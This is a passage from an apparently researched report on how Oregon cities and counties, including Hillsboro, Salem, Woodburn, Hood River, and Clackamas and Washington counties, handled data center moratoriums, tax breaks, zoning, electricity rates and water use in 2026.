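It is unclear what the board decided on August 11. The agenda from Clackamas County (2026) lists the staff options for discussion but not the result. On September 4, Megaw listed the county among the local governments that had "started the moratorium process". If that is correct, the commissioners rejected their staff's advice. But Megaw gives no vote or date for the county, and the phrase could mean anything from an instruction to staff to a formal notice to DLCD.

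Clackamas County's *Business Meeting* (2026), the agenda and draft minutes for September 10, lists no hearing or vote on data centers. The board's two public hearings that day were about transferring roads to Canby and Oregon City. This doesn't contradict Megaw, because the county could not have held a final hearing on a moratorium before September 25 even if it had notified DLCD on August 11. A notice in DLCD's files would confirm that the county formally started the process, but not that it finished.

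The board's schedule makes it a little less likely that the reported Oregon City vote was the county's. The board took up data centers at Tuesday meetings and holds its regular business meetings on Thursdays, but the reported date of the vote, November 4, was a Wednesday.

### Why a county moratorium would not cover Oregon City

A county moratorium would apply only to unincorporated land, so the "countywide" one Helm called for would not have stopped a data center in Oregon City, Wilsonville or any other city. Siemens, for example, could have applied to expand its data center under Wilsonville's code. The county also could not have changed the tax breaks in Oregon City's enterprise zone, because it does not sponsor that zone.

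An Oregon City moratorium would leave the opposite gap, because a developer could still apply to the county to build on suitably zoned land just outside the city limits. To close both gaps, the city and the county would each have to adopt a moratorium.

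## Hillsboro and Washington County

Hillsboro has more data centers than any other city in Oregon, and in July 2026 it became the first in the state to adopt a moratorium on new ones, as Bartholomew reported. Its council was responding to finished buildings, pending projects and tax breaks that the city had already approved, whereas Clackamas County's commissioners had debated a hypothetical project. Washington County, which controls zoning outside Hillsboro and its neighboring cities, considered a moratorium five weeks later and decided against one.

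### Data centers on Hillsboro's industrial land

Hillsboro counted 23 data center sites on 570 acres in July, according to Megaw. Sixteen were complete, and the other seven were under construction or in permitting. A site can hold several buildings, which helps explain why the directory Data Center Maps listed 35 data centers in the city that month.

The total had risen quickly. The City of Hillsboro's *Data Centers*, a Q&A for residents, lists 18 sites on about 429 acres in March. By early June developers had applied to build on three more, bringing the total to 21 sites on 470 acres, according to Right Now Oregon's *Hillsboro expands data center discussion* (2026). The city said that was about 8% of the North Hillsboro industrial area, so the July total would be close to 10%. In June the city also knew of five potential sites that had not entered permitting, on about 177 acres. Two of those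 may account for the increase in July.

Developers had good reason to want more land in Hillsboro. CBRE's *Hillsboro, OR*, a market summary from a commercial real estate firm, reports that the city ended 2025 with 475.4 MW of data center capacity and a vacancy rate of 0.2%, which left about 1 MW to rent. CBRE attributes the shortage partly to the urban growth boundary and to limits on power transmission.

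Most of Hillsboro's data centers are colocation facilities, in which an operator rents space, power and cooling to other companies. The city cites a 2025 study by the real estate firm Jones Lang LaSalle, which found that 80% of Hillsboro's data centers support technology industries and development. The city also argues that some manufacturers need a data center nearby. A complete ban could therefore have hurt the industries the city wanted to save its land for.

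### The tax breaks and the lawsuit

Companies applied for 17 enterprise zone tax breaks for data centers in Hillsboro after the legislature passed House Bill 4084 in March 2026 and before the bill's pause began on June 6. The applications came from eight companies and covered 11 sites, according to the City of Hillsboro. Ten were for four vacant sites the companies had already bought, and seven were for data centers already operating.

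*Hillsboro data center fight heads to court* (Bartholomew, 2026) lists seven of the companies: Adobe, CoreWeave, Dropbox, Flexential, NTT, QTS and SI POR03E. The eighth may be the chip designer Nvidia, which appears in *Politicians Join State's Largest Teachers' Union to Sue Oregon Municipalities* (The Corvallis Advocate, 2026). Possible sites for new data centers included farmland on two roads and a closed corporate park.

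Opposition to data centers in Hillsboro was already growing. In April, City Councilor Kipperlyn Sinclair led a group of residents seeking a moratorium to give the city time to study the economic, energy and environmental effects (Axios, *Oregon data center growth meets pushback from residents*, 2026). In May, *The Oregonian* revealed that the city had approved tax breaks extending decades into the future. More than 200 people came to the June 2 council meeting to object to the tax breaks (Bartholomew, *Hillsboro residents push back on ‘data center explosion’*, 2026).

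Opponents sued later that month. The lead plaintiff is 1000 Friends of Oregon, a nonprofit that defends the state's land use system. Sinclair joined the suit, as did the Oregon Education Association, the state's largest teachers' union, along with local farmers and other groups. The plaintiffs are suing the city, the county, several officials and seven companies. They petitioned the Washington County Circuit Court for a writ of review, asking it to decide whether the local governments acted lawfully.

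The plaintiffs allege that the city and county rushed the approvals through in March and April without proper public notice or council oversight. The city replies that its economic development director signs the agreements as the zone's manager, an administrative role, and that staff must approve any application that meets state law and local policy. State law requires the city to post the terms of an agreement online for 21 days, but with the company's name removed.

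The plaintiffs also allege that the city approved up to 25 years of back-to-back tax exemptions at some sites. The city answers that each application covers a single period of three to five years and that no asset can be exempt twice. However, a company that later buys new equipment can apply for another exemption. Ten applications for four vacant sites would fit the plaintiffs' claim that companies lined up several exemptions in advance, although some of the ten could be for separate buildings.

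The plaintiffs' best argument may be that city staff had no authority to approve tax breaks for years after the enterprise zone program ends. Hillsboro's zone is due to expire on June 30, 2028, and the statewide program on June 30, 2032. According to 1000 Friends, most of the 17 applications would extend tax breaks past 2032, and some would reach 2051. The city says staff can't reject a qualifying application, but that doesn't fully answer the argument, because the dispute is over whether these applications qualified.

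Estimates of the money involved vary. The Corvallis Advocate, citing *The Oregonian*, reports that technology companies saved nearly $90 million through standard enterprise zones in Washington County in 2025. 1000 Friends uses the *Hillsboro Herald* editor's estimate of $117.3 million to $124.9 million a year for Hillsboro alone. The two figures are hard to reconcile, since Hillsboro is only part of the county but has the higher estimate.

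A ruling for the plaintiffs would cancel tax breaks but would not stop anyone from building. The city had to change its land use rules to block construction.

### The resolution of July 27

The Hillsboro council began with the development code. The code had no category for data centers, so staff treated them as "Industrial Services", according to the city's *June 9 Special Work Session on Data Centers* (2026). In most industrial zones, staff could approve a data center after a public notice, without a council vote, though people could appeal the decision. At the June 9 session, the council asked staff to look into a separate definition and additional standards for data centers.

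On July 27 the council voted unanimously for a 120-day moratorium. The public had only one day's notice of the meeting, but the 45-day rule would still have required the city to notify DLCD by June 12, three days after the work session. The city did not mention the DLCD notice when it announced the moratorium. Failure to send it could have been grounds for an appeal, but the 21-day appeal period would have ended in mid-August.

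Under the resolution, the city stopped accepting land use applications for new or expanded data centers and battery storage facilities proposed as a "primary use" of a site. The City of Hillsboro explains that a facility is a primary use if it exceeds any of these limits:

- 20% of the total floor area of the structures on the site
- 20% of the original construction value
- 20%, or 20 MW, of the site's contracted or available electrical capacity

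A business that needs its own server room can therefore still apply to build one, provided it is small enough. Suppose a manufacturer plans a factory with a server hall inside it:

| Measure | Whole site | Server hall | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area | 500,000 square feet | 40,000 square feet | 8% |
| Construction value | $400 million | $60 million | 15% |
| Electrical capacity | 50 MW | 12 MW | 24% |

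The server hall is well within the first two limits but exceeds the third, so the city would refuse the application. The manufacturer could reapply with a server hall of 10 MW, which is exactly 20% of the site's capacity. The electrical limit matters because servers, especially those for AI, use a lot of power in a small space. A limit on floor area alone would allow this server hall and much more powerful ones.

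The 20 MW limit matters only on sites with more than 100 MW of electrical capacity, because 20% of a smaller site's capacity is already less than 20 MW. Without the limit, a chip factory with 200 MW could have added 40 MW of servers, as much as an average hyperscale facility in the Harvard-led study.

Projects with earlier land use applications were exempt, so most or all of the seven unfinished sites in the July inventory could go ahead. A tax break application did not count as a land use application, so a company with an approved tax break for a vacant site could still have been too late to build there. The moratorium mainly affected sites that had not yet entered permitting. If two of the five potential sites from June had applied by late July, about 77 of the five sites' 177 acres were left.

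### Objections from business and energy groups

Most of the people who testified on July 27 supported the moratorium. The Washington County Chamber of Commerce, the Westside Economic Alliance and three unions representing electricians, carpenters and other workers opposed it.

Jen Little, the chamber's vice president of public affairs, called data centers critical infrastructure. She said the city should not consider a moratorium until it had completed its normal planning process, consulted the people affected and let the governor's advisory committee finish its work. But if Hillsboro had waited for the committee's final report in December, developers could have kept applying under the old code for four more months.

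Portland General Electric and clean energy advocates objected only to including battery storage facilities, arguing that batteries make the electricity system more reliable. Adam Capage of Renewable Northwest told the council that batteries already supported affordable electric service in Hillsboro.

Councilors Cristian Salgado and Rob Harris agreed that batteries and data centers are different, though developers often build them together. They voted to include batteries because the city needed time to understand the effects of both and write rules for them. The development code did not specifically address battery storage, but that gap alone doesn't show that batteries would cause irrevocable public harm, as the moratorium statute requires. The resolution also doesn't distinguish a battery that serves a data center from one that helps the utility supply homes. The energy groups' objection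 was stronger than the chamber's, because the city could have left batteries out without giving data center developers more time to apply.

### The new zoning rules

The council's vote left open how many more data centers the city would accept. In the KLCC radio interview *Just say no to data centers* (2026), reporter Mike Rogoway called the moratorium a "180-degree reversal" after years of tax breaks, but he thought it could lead to either slower growth or a complete ban. He listed the loss of industrial land among residents' concerns. Similarly, the city wanted its new code to allow data centers in ways that supported manufacturers and other employers with living-wage jobs.

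The city divided the work into two phases. The first would define data centers and battery storage facilities and set where each could be built. The second, planned for winter and spring 2027, would cover design standards such as height, buffers and green building requirements. The city wanted local studies before writing those standards, partly so the rules could withstand a legal challenge.

A survey for residents, the City of Hillsboro's *Data & Energy Storage in Hillsboro*, describes the draft rules of August. The old code allowed data centers in every industrial zone, one commercial zone and three mixed-use zones. The draft would have limited stand-alone data centers to two industrial zones and capped the total acreage in each:

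| Zone | Proposed cap | Already built or approved | Left for new data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial Park | 215 acres | about 203 acres | 12 acres |
| Industrial Sanctuary | 310 acres | about 293 acres | 17 acres |

The 16 finished sites in the June inventory average about 22 acres, so neither zone would have had room for another data center of typical size, let alone a hyperscale campus. The caps did not apply to Jackson East, a newer industrial area that already had its own acreage limits. In most of the city, the draft would have come close to a permanent ban on large stand-alone data centers. Other businesses could still have had a data center as a smaller, secondary use of their property, possibly with limits on its type and size.

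The first phase was also due to require data center developers to confirm utility service before applying. Clackamas County's staff memo mentions no such check for electricity.

Hillsboro planned to release the draft only 24 hours before the planning commission first discussed it on August 12. At the public hearing on August 26, speakers raised concerns about loopholes and environmental effects, and commissioners disagreed about the pace of the work. According to Govly's *Hillsboro Planning Commission Meeting August 26, 2026* (2026), a short summary of the meeting, commissioners also discussed buffers around schools and a requirement for public hearings on new projects. They continued deliberating on September 9.

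The council unanimously approved new zoning rules in October, according to The Portland Focal's *Hillsboro Weighs Extending Data Center Moratorium as City Drafts Environmental Rules* (2026). The rules set where data centers and energy storage facilities can operate and how developers must seek approval. It is unclear whether the council kept the acreage caps or added the school buffers. The article mistakenly places the July moratorium after the October vote, so it is not a strong source for the details.

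Hillsboro appears to have replaced the most important part of its old code in under three months. Clackamas County's staff had estimated that an amendment would take six to nine months. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Hillsboro made the project a top priority and postponed its design standards, but Hillsboro's example shows that a city can make a narrow change within 120 days.

### The vote on an extension

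The council was due to vote on November 17 on whether to extend the moratorium beyond November 24, but the result is unconfirmed. In early December, the City of Hillsboro's *Data & Energy Storage in Hillsboro* (2026), the project's main web page, still said that the council "could extend" the moratorium. That wording dates from the summer, so the city may just not have updated the page.

If the council approved the full six months, the moratorium will last until late May 2027. Otherwise it ended on November 24, and developers can apply again under the October zoning rules.

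The October rules made an extension harder to justify. The city would have had to find that the problem behind the moratorium still existed, after deciding where data centers could go. It could argue that it still had no standards for noise, buffers or backup generators, and that data centers approved before the second phase would never have to meet them. That argument is reasonable if the new rules left a lot of land open to data centers. If the council adopted the caps in the August draft, an extension would protect only about 29 acres outside Jackson East, though it would also stop existing data centers from expanding onto more land.

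The vote may also matter less than it would have in the summer. OPB's *Oregon counties, cities say data center moratorium could cost them millions* (2026) reports that Governor Kotek's pause on certain air and water permits for data centers lasts through July. A large data center with many diesel generators might therefore be unable to open even if the city approved it. Hillsboro officials supported the push to slow and regulate data centers, OPB reported, while officials in eastern and central Oregon said the pause had blindsided them.

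### Why Washington County declined a moratorium

Washington County's commissioners considered a moratorium on September 1 and decided not to pursue one. Megaw explains that they had little land to protect. About 93% of the county's unincorporated land is rural, where data centers are not allowed. Of the remaining land, only eight parcels had the right industrial zoning, and all eight were already developed. No developer had applied to build a data center.

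The county's code, like many others in Oregon, had no specific rules for data centers. The commissioners accepted the risk that, without such rules, the county would have to approve any application that met its general standards.

They may have relied too much on the eight parcels already being developed, since a company can buy an old building and replace it. One of the possible data center sites in Hillsboro was a closed corporate park. Still, the county could deal with so few parcels through an ordinary code amendment, without the findings and deadlines of a moratorium.

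The commissioners agreed instead to draft a resolution acknowledging public concern, and they called the result a "de facto moratorium". That phrase is misleading because such a resolution can't stop developers from applying, and the county could violate the state law against informal freezes if staff refused to process applications because of it. The real obstacle to new data centers was the shortage of suitable land. The board did not rule out reconsidering.

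Beaverton and Tigard, also in Washington County, made similar choices. Beaverton's council passed a resolution supporting a data center ban but did not adopt a moratorium, and Tigard told its staff to stop work on the issue. A large data center seemed unlikely in either city. The industrial land available in Oregon City would be a better guide to whether it needed a moratorium than other local governments' decisions.

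### The November election

Two months later, candidates who had promised to rein in data centers won by a landslide in the county, according to Brannan (2026), in *Fury over data centers drove progressives to flip Washington Co*. Sinclair, the Hillsboro councilor who had led the call for a moratorium and then sued over the tax breaks, ran for the county commission. The winners take office in January 2027, so the board that declined a moratorium in September remained in charge until then.

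Tax breaks were a major issue in the campaign. Brannan reports public anger at nearly half a billion dollars in tax breaks that local governments had promised to data centers in 2026. A statewide poll in August found that 73% of Oregonians opposed such tax breaks and 66% wanted cities to ban data center construction, with similar opposition across political parties. Sam Diaz, who is executive director of 1000 Friends and helps lead the coalition against data centers, saw the election results as a message to state leaders that voters wanted a new direction for the economy. The candidates had also campaigned on the cost of living, so the results don't measure opposition to data centers alone.

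Brannan interviewed five of the winners. Their main goal at the state level is a three-year moratorium on new data centers, which would give lawmakers time to study them. One of the five, State Senator-elect Myrna Muñoz of Hillsboro, said that politicians had "sold out" the county to corporations.

The new commissioners will have less power over data centers than the campaign might suggest. They can reopen the September decision, but a county moratorium would apply to the same eight parcels and would not cover Hillsboro, where the data centers are. They may have more influence over the tax breaks, because the county is a defendant in the lawsuit and could change its position. The three-year moratorium would require action by the legislature.

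## Salem, Woodburn and Hood River

Salem, Woodburn and Hood River had little or no data center industry when their councils took up moratoriums in 2026. Hood River acted first, adopting its pause in April although it had received no applications. Woodburn began the formal process on July 31, when officials there knew that a developer had looked at land in the city. Salem's council started in early August, a few days after the same developer filed a proposal for a $5.1 billion campus.

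### Verrus and the nondisclosure agreement

Verrus is a California company that builds data centers and leases space in them to other firms. It calls its Salem project Oakline at Mill Creek, after the Mill Creek Corporate Center, an industrial area in the city's southeast. *Salem Weighs $5 Billion Data Center Proposal* (Megaw, 2026) describes a plan for three data center buildings and a utility substation.

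Salem's code names data centers, whereas Hillsboro's had no category for them. The City of Salem's *Topics of Interest* (2026), a set of answers for residents, explains that the code adopted in 2014 lists data centers as an allowed use in "Employment Center" zones such as Mill Creek. Listing them gave the city no extra control. Staff check an application against the code's standards, neighbors have 14 days to comment, and the city holds a public hearing only if someone appeals the decision within 15 days.

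Salem signed a nondisclosure agreement with Verrus in March 2025. City staff then held an introductory meeting with the company, a second on the city's development process and three on technical matters such as site design and utilities. They also discussed how to protect a grove of heritage oak trees. In June 2026 City Manager Krishna Namburi learned that the project was moving ahead and sought to have the city released from the agreement. The city was released on July 8, and Namburi told the council and the public about the project at the July 13 council meeting.

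The city defends such agreements as common practice, because companies share confidential plans while comparing locations. The secrecy probably kept the council from acting in time. Verrus filed its application on July 31, 18 days after the council meeting. Under the 45-day notice rule, a city that notified DLCD on July 14 could not have adopted a moratorium before August 28. If the council had known about the project in 2025, it would have had more than a year to change the code.

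The agreement was also still in force on May 27, when Verrus applied to the Marion County Assessor for a standard three-year enterprise zone tax exemption. The state's pause on new exemptions began ten days later. The assessor's approval did not require a council vote.

After those three years, the city expects the campus to add substantially to its revenue. It compares an investment of more than $5 billion with a current tax base of about $16.7 billion. This comparison probably overstates the gain, because servers lose value quickly and, as in Hillsboro, a company that buys new equipment may be able to apply for another exemption. The city would also collect a 5% franchise fee on the campus's electric bill.

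### The protest and the cancelled land sale

Opposition grew within two weeks of the announcement. Protesters brought a guillotine to the July 27 council meeting and cornered a company representative, whom police escorted out, according to Tom's Hardware's *Protesters haul a guillotine to city council meeting*. The council voted that night to look into banning nondisclosure agreements with data center companies, according to Salem Reporter's *Salem council votes to explore banning NDAs with data center companies* (2026). The council also ordered a task force on data centers.

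Governor Kotek then cancelled the sale of 32 acres of state land that Verrus had planned to buy for the campus. *Oregon Cancels Land Sale for $5.1 Billion Salem Data Center* (McNamara, 2026) reported the decision on July 31 and linked it to public concern about the grid, electricity costs and water. *Gov. Kotek pauses data centers on state land* (States Newsroom, 2026), published in September, appears to date her intervention to March.

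The cancellation much more likely happened in late July, because McNamara describes it as a response to public pushback, and the public did not know about the project until July 13. The States Newsroom sentence could also mean that Verrus proposed the data center in March.

Verrus continued the project after losing the state land. On July 31 its subsidiary Alderstone, LLC, applied to build two one-story data centers with a combined footprint of 600,000 square feet, according to w.media's *Verrus data center filing sidesteps land-sale block and looming moratorium* (2026). States Newsroom reports that the site is privately owned.

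### Why a moratorium would not stop the first phase

Under Oregon's rule on filed applications, Salem must judge these two buildings by the code in force on July 31, regardless of any later moratorium or code change.

On August 28, the City of Salem (2026) notified Alderstone that its application was incomplete. The company has until January 27, 2027, to supply what is missing or tell the city that it will not. If it does neither, the application becomes void, and a new one would be subject to whatever rules Salem has by then.

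The protection covers only what is in the application. Verrus's earlier outline included a third building, which would need its own approval, and a moratorium could delay that approval. The company would also need land for any later phase, and the governor has since paused sales of state land for data centers.

Filing the application also made it harder for city officials to discuss the project. When OPB asked to interview the mayor and council in August, the city declined because any statement might look like "bias or prejudgment" of the application.

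### The company's case for its design

Verrus argues that its campus would avoid the problems people associate with data centers. The main difference is that Verrus uses batteries and software it calls "power orchestration technology" for backup power instead of diesel generators, according to *Proposed data center in Salem stalled* (Frost, 2026), an OPB radio interview with the company's chief executive, Nelson Abramson.

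Abramson said the design would make the campus a responsive part of the grid and help hold down electricity rates. A utility has to build enough capacity for the few hours a year when its customers use the most power. A data center that can run on its own batteries during those hours adds less to the peak, so the utility can sell it power for the rest of the year without expanding the system as much.

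This is a good argument in principle, but Abramson did not say how much power the campus would draw or how long the batteries could supply it. Without those numbers, nobody outside the company can judge whether the batteries would make up for the extra load. A one-hour battery would do little about a peak that lasts all evening. When residents asked about electricity demand, the city answered that it had not yet received an application.

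Using the batteries instead of diesel generators might also let a campus avoid part of the governor's October halt on environmental permits, though it could still need a water permit.

Verrus describes its cooling as "extremely low-water". The system cools mainly with air and sprays a fine mist on the hottest days to lower the temperature and save electricity. OPB's interviewer cited *Salem Reporter* figures of 39 million gallons a year and up to 3 million gallons on the hottest days. Abramson compared the annual amount to the water use of three sit-down restaurants. For that to be accurate, each restaurant would have to use 13 million gallons a year, or about 36,000 gallons a day, far more than an ordinary restaurant uses.

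The annual total is still low for a large data center. A facility that used 5 million gallons every day, the upper figure in Clackamas County's worksheet, would need almost 50 times as much. Peak use is more of a concern, because most of the demand could fall in a few hot weeks, when homes and farms also need more water. Thirteen days at 3 million gallons a day would use the whole year's total. Abramson said the company was discussing binding limits on its water use. A daily limit would protect the city's supply better than an annual one.

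The campus would create few permanent jobs for its cost. The city expects 75, or about $68 million of investment per job. Abramson gave a range of 75 to 100, plus 1,000 construction jobs, and said these figures exclude the tenants' own staff. Abramson also cited a union electrician who said about 100 electricians still work at a data center in Prineville years after its completion. That is one person's estimate for one site, though a data center plausibly needs electricians long after it opens.

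OPB had also asked its audience what conditions data centers should meet. One person wanted them to pay taxes with no exemptions and invest in the surrounding area. Abramson responded to several of that person's points and noted that state law requires Verrus to pay the full cost of delivering its power. Abramson also said the company would pay "a whole bunch of property taxes", but did not mention the three-year exemption.

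Verrus has offered a community benefits agreement, a binding contract under which it would pay for local improvements. The city supports the idea and suggests the agreement could include accountability measures as the city learns more about utility use. But its bargaining position is weak because it has to approve an application that meets its code, whether or not Verrus signs.

### What Salem adopted

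In early August Salem's council voted unanimously to begin the process of adopting a moratorium, Frost reports. Whether it has held a final vote is unconfirmed. OPB's *Woodburn council passes moratorium on new data centers* (2026), published on September 15, lists Salem among the cities that had already passed temporary bans, but the dates make that doubtful. On August 3 w.media wrote that the council had yet to discuss the moratorium. Even if the city had notified DLCD that day, the council could not have held a final vote before September 17. Unless city staff gave notice before the council asked for a moratorium, OPB probably counted the August vote as the ban.

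Salem's task force is better documented. The City of Salem's *Salem To Host First Of Three Town Halls On Data Centers* (2026) lists town halls on September 15, October 6 and October 20, along with a survey in English and Spanish. Residents could comment on water, noise, jobs and electricity, and the last meeting was for reviewing draft recommendations. The task force's proposal is due before the council on December 7. Because the task force was assigned to manage data center growth while balancing economic, environmental and community interests, it seems more likely to propose new standards than a permanent ban.

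If the council did adopt a moratorium on September 17, the 120 days would end on January 15, 2027, less than six weeks after the task force reports. The council would probably need an extension to turn the proposal into code.

A moratorium may not affect many projects in Salem. The city says very few sites have enough land and the right zoning for a data center, and the old rules already cover the first phase of the one known project. The main effect could be on Verrus's later buildings.

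### Woodburn's moratorium

Woodburn, between Salem and Portland, acted before any developer had applied to build there. It notified DLCD on July 31, the day Verrus filed in Salem. The City of Woodburn (2026) said in August that it had received no applications, although Verrus had evaluated industrial sites in and around the city. After the September vote, a Verrus spokesperson told OPB that the company had no near-term plans to build in Woodburn.

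On September 14, Woodburn's city council voted unanimously to stop accepting or deciding on permit applications and building plans for new "data storage, processing, and information technology centers", a category in the city's existing development ordinance. Other industries are exempt.

Woodburn's moratorium is simpler than Hillsboro's. It does not include battery storage as a separate category. The city's announcement mentions no size limit like Hillsboro's 20% tests, so it is unclear whether a factory could still build a large server room for its own use. That depends on how the ordinance defines a data center and how staff treat one that is only part of another business.

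Water was the city's most specific concern. City Manager Scott Derickson told OPB that a single data center could need more water than the city can provide, and that the city's water plan might not allow it to allocate that much. He was also unsure whether the city could meet the demand for power. Community Development Director Chris Kerr said the scale of these projects was "beyond anything we've ever seen before". Residents who had asked the council for restrictions a month earlier were more worried about utility bills, public health and farming.

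Woodburn's concern about water is reasonable, but without a proposal the city would have struggled to prove a shortage of public facilities. The moratorium's 120-day length suggests that the city relied on compelling need instead.

Opponents could have argued that Woodburn only needed a code amendment requiring developers to prove they had enough water. Clackamas County already asks applicants for a statement from their water provider. Woodburn's best answer would be that a developer known to be looking at local sites could have applied before such an amendment took effect. The developer's interest made an application more likely in Woodburn than in Clackamas County.

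Woodburn had also hired Thomas Consulting Group before the vote to review its zoning, utility planning, environmental rules and noise standards. The contract helps show that the city had the resources to write new rules in time, which is one of the findings state law requires. Michelle Thomas, the firm's founder, said most cities first deal with a large data center when "a proposal is already on the table and the clock is running". That fairly describes what happened in Salem, though Thomas was promoting her firm's work.

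Some residents wanted a permanent ban. Councilor Mark Wilk was not sure the city could adopt one, but said it could set rules for deciding whether a data center was compatible with the city.

The moratorium will end on January 12, 2027, unless the council extends it. To hold an extension hearing by then, the council would have to notify DLCD by December 29. Woodburn most closely matches the reported Oregon City decision, because it chose a 120-day pause with no application pending and took the 45 days the law requires.

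### Hood River's symbolic pause

Hood River, a small city on the Columbia River east of Portland, had even less reason to expect a large data center. Gorge Radio's *HR Council Moves Toward Moratorium On Data Center Development* reports that a standard-size data center takes up about 40 acres and that no commercial or industrial parcel in the city could hold one. Councilor Anna Cavaleri voted to have staff draft a moratorium but called it "a solution looking for a problem".

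Councilor Doug Stepina had asked for it. According to Columbia Gorge News, Stepina was concerned about environmental effects and exaggerated promises of jobs. Stepina accepted that the city had little land for data centers, but said "that doesn't mean there's no land". Hillsboro's finished sites average about 22 acres, which supports that caution, because a data center of that size might fit where a 40-acre one would not.

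Hood River was already rewriting its development code, which had no provisions for data centers, and expected to finish by the fall. Planning Director Dustin Nilsen indicated that the code was long out of date. On April 27 the council unanimously approved a moratorium until December 31, Columbia Gorge News reported. Stepina cited the "breakneck speed" of data center construction across the country as a reason not to wait for an application.

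The moratorium probably did not comply with state law. It was to last 248 days, more than twice the limit for a compelling-need moratorium on urban land and longer than the six months allowed for a shortage of public facilities. To vote on April 27, the city would have had to notify DLCD by March 13, but in April the council was still deciding whether to draft a resolution. A landowner or state agency could have appealed, but few people had a reason to because there was no developer and no large site.

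Hood River's council renewed its pause in November. Walker's *Data center pause renewed by Hood River City Council* calls it "largely symbolic" and a statement of the council's concerns about large data centers. The new end date is unconfirmed. The renewal suggests that the new code was running late, since the original moratorium was meant to last until the city finished it.

### Which city acted first

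Hood River's council adopted a moratorium on April 27, three months before Hillsboro enacted its own on July 27. Coverage of Hood River's vote shows that Bartholomew was wrong to call Hillsboro the first city in Oregon to adopt one.

*Data center moratorium in Skamania*, an article by Walker and Zeigenfuss about a neighboring county in Washington, dates Hood River's moratorium to April 13, when the council told staff to draft the resolution. Hood River was first by either date.

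Hillsboro may still have been the first Oregon city to use the 120-day limit for data centers. It was certainly the first of the two cities to adopt a moratorium that blocked construction developers were likely to propose.

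## What Oregon's existing data centers show about power, water, air and taxes

Officials in Woodburn and Clackamas County had to judge data centers without a large one nearby to study. Other parts of Oregon have had them for up to 20 years, which provides some evidence of how they affect electricity bills, water supplies, air and tax revenue. Evidence from one city doesn't easily apply to another. Wirkkala and Ferreira caution that a small telecommunications facility and a hyperscale campus both count as data centers but differ greatly in electricity use, investment and jobs.

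### Electricity bills

The Oregon Public Utility Commission sets an investor-owned utility's rates mainly by deciding how much money the utility needs to cover its costs, then dividing that amount among classes of customers, such as households and factories. A new data center can raise other customers' bills if the utility has to build power plants and lines that cost more per megawatt than its old ones and all customers share the expense.

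Suppose a utility has a peak demand of 1,000 MW and pays $100 million a year for its plants and lines. New data centers add 100 MW, and the equipment to serve them costs another $30 million a year. The commission could divide the $130 million in two ways:

| Customers | Peak demand | Cost before | All costs shared by peak demand | New costs charged to data centers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Households | 500 MW | $50.0 million | $59.1 million | $45.5 million |
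| Other businesses | 450 MW | $45.0 million | $53.2 million | $40.9 million |
| Data centers | 50 MW, then 150 MW | $5.0 million | $17.7 million | $43.6 million |

If everyone shares the new costs, households pay $9.1 million more even though they use no more power. If data centers pay for the new equipment, households pay less than before, because the data centers also pay a larger share of the old costs.

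The 2025 POWER Act requires the commission to charge large data centers in proportion to what it costs to serve them, or to assign those costs to them directly. It applies to facilities that can use 20 MW or more and mainly provide computing services. *Oregon approves PGE’s 29.7% rate hike for data centers under landmark law* (Samayoa, 2026) describes the new rate class as including large industrial users, but a paper mill of the same size stays in its old class. The new class does include landlords with data center tenants, so a colocation operator can't easily avoid the higher rates by renting to many small customers.

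The POWER Act covers only investor-owned utilities and expires in 2035, according to *POWER Act Implementation*, a presentation by commission staff (Moser and Stevens, 2026). So it does not protect customers of cooperatives and public utility districts.

Portland General Electric was the first utility to apply the Act. The Oregon Public Utility Commission's *Order No. 26-154* (2026), issued in May, uses a formula called the peak growth modifier, which divides the cost of plants and lines built to meet growing demand among customer classes according to how much each class added to peak demand. The utility wanted to limit this treatment to between three and ten years. Consumer and environmental groups objected, and the commission decided that the treatment should continue until someone shows that the equipment no longer serves growth.

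The order also protects other customers if a data center uses less power than it reserved. A data center must pay for at least 90% of the generation and transmission capacity in its contract, so one that reserves 100 MW and draws only 40 MW still pays for 90 MW. Contracts last 10 to 30 years. A company that leaves early owes the minimum payments for the remaining years, plus the value of the local lines and equipment the utility built for it.

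The new rates took effect on July 8. The Oregon Public Utility Commission's *PUC approves PGE rate updates resulting in higher bills for data centers* lists an average increase of 29% for data centers. Samayoa's 29.7% may reflect late corrections that slightly raised the data center rate. Household rates fell by 1.3%, which saves a typical customer $1.91 a month on a bill of about $147. Commercial rates fell by 2.1% and other industrial rates by 1.4%.

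Three weeks later the utility announced a plan to raise household rates again, according to OPB's *Portland General Electric proposes to raise residential rates by nearly 4%* (2026). The increase would add a little under $6 a month to the same typical bill, about three times what the July decision saved. The utility's plans include replacing old transmission towers, some in an area of high fire risk. The POWER Act changes how much of the utility's costs each customer pays, but it can't stop total costs from rising for other reasons.

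The protection also depends on which projects count as growth. The Oregon Citizens' Utility Board, a consumer group, pointed out that the utility makes the first judgment about its own projects. The utility had classed the Hillsboro Reliability Project, a set of grid upgrades in the city with the most data centers, as a cost of the whole system. The commission adopted the utility's definition of growth, with additions from the commission's staff, and called it a starting point. The group's objection is serious because households help pay for any project the utility leaves out of the growth category.

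The formula leaves out some costs. The commission found that very large data centers raise prices across the region by competing for clean power and space on transmission lines, but it could not isolate the amount. It therefore added a surcharge of one cent per kilowatt-hour for data centers with 100 MW or more of capacity. The surcharge funds efficiency work and repairs in the homes of people who struggle with their energy bills. A 100 MW data center running at 80% of capacity would pay about $7 million a year.

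Portland General Electric serves Oregon City, so a data center of 20 MW or more there would pay the new rates. Several 15 MW data centers could add up to a large load without paying those rates, the minimum payments or the exit fees. Small data centers are also the most likely to fit on Oregon City's land. Verrus, the company behind the Salem project, asked the commission for a separate rate for data centers that can cut their demand at busy times. The commission declined, but said it would consider credits for such data centers in individual contracts.

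### Water in The Dalles

In 2006, Google opened its first data center in The Dalles, a city of about 16,200 people. It used 12% of the city's water in 2012 and about a third in 2024, according to Ehrlich (2026), in *As Google’s water demands grow, The Dalles aims to pull more*. Its annual use rose from 104 million to 434 million gallons over those years. In 2025, Google used nearly 550 million gallons, or about 1.5 million a day, which was almost 40% of the city's total, according to OregonLive's *More Oregon water for Google’s data centers, more concern over secrecy* (2026).

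Data centers elsewhere in Oregon use far less:

| Location | Year | Water | Data centers included |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Dalles | 2025 | about 550 million gallons | Google's campuses |
| Central Oregon | 2024 | about 70 million gallons | one site of 4.6 million square feet |
| Hillsboro | 2025 | about 111 million gallons | about 14 sites |

The central Oregon figure comes from *Data Centers and Water* (Cochran, Hildebrand and colleagues, 2026), a draft that Portland State University prepared for policymakers using data from Meta. The figure counts only water that evaporates, which the draft assumes is 80% of the water the site takes in. If so, the site took in about 88 million gallons, a fifth of Google's intake in the same year.

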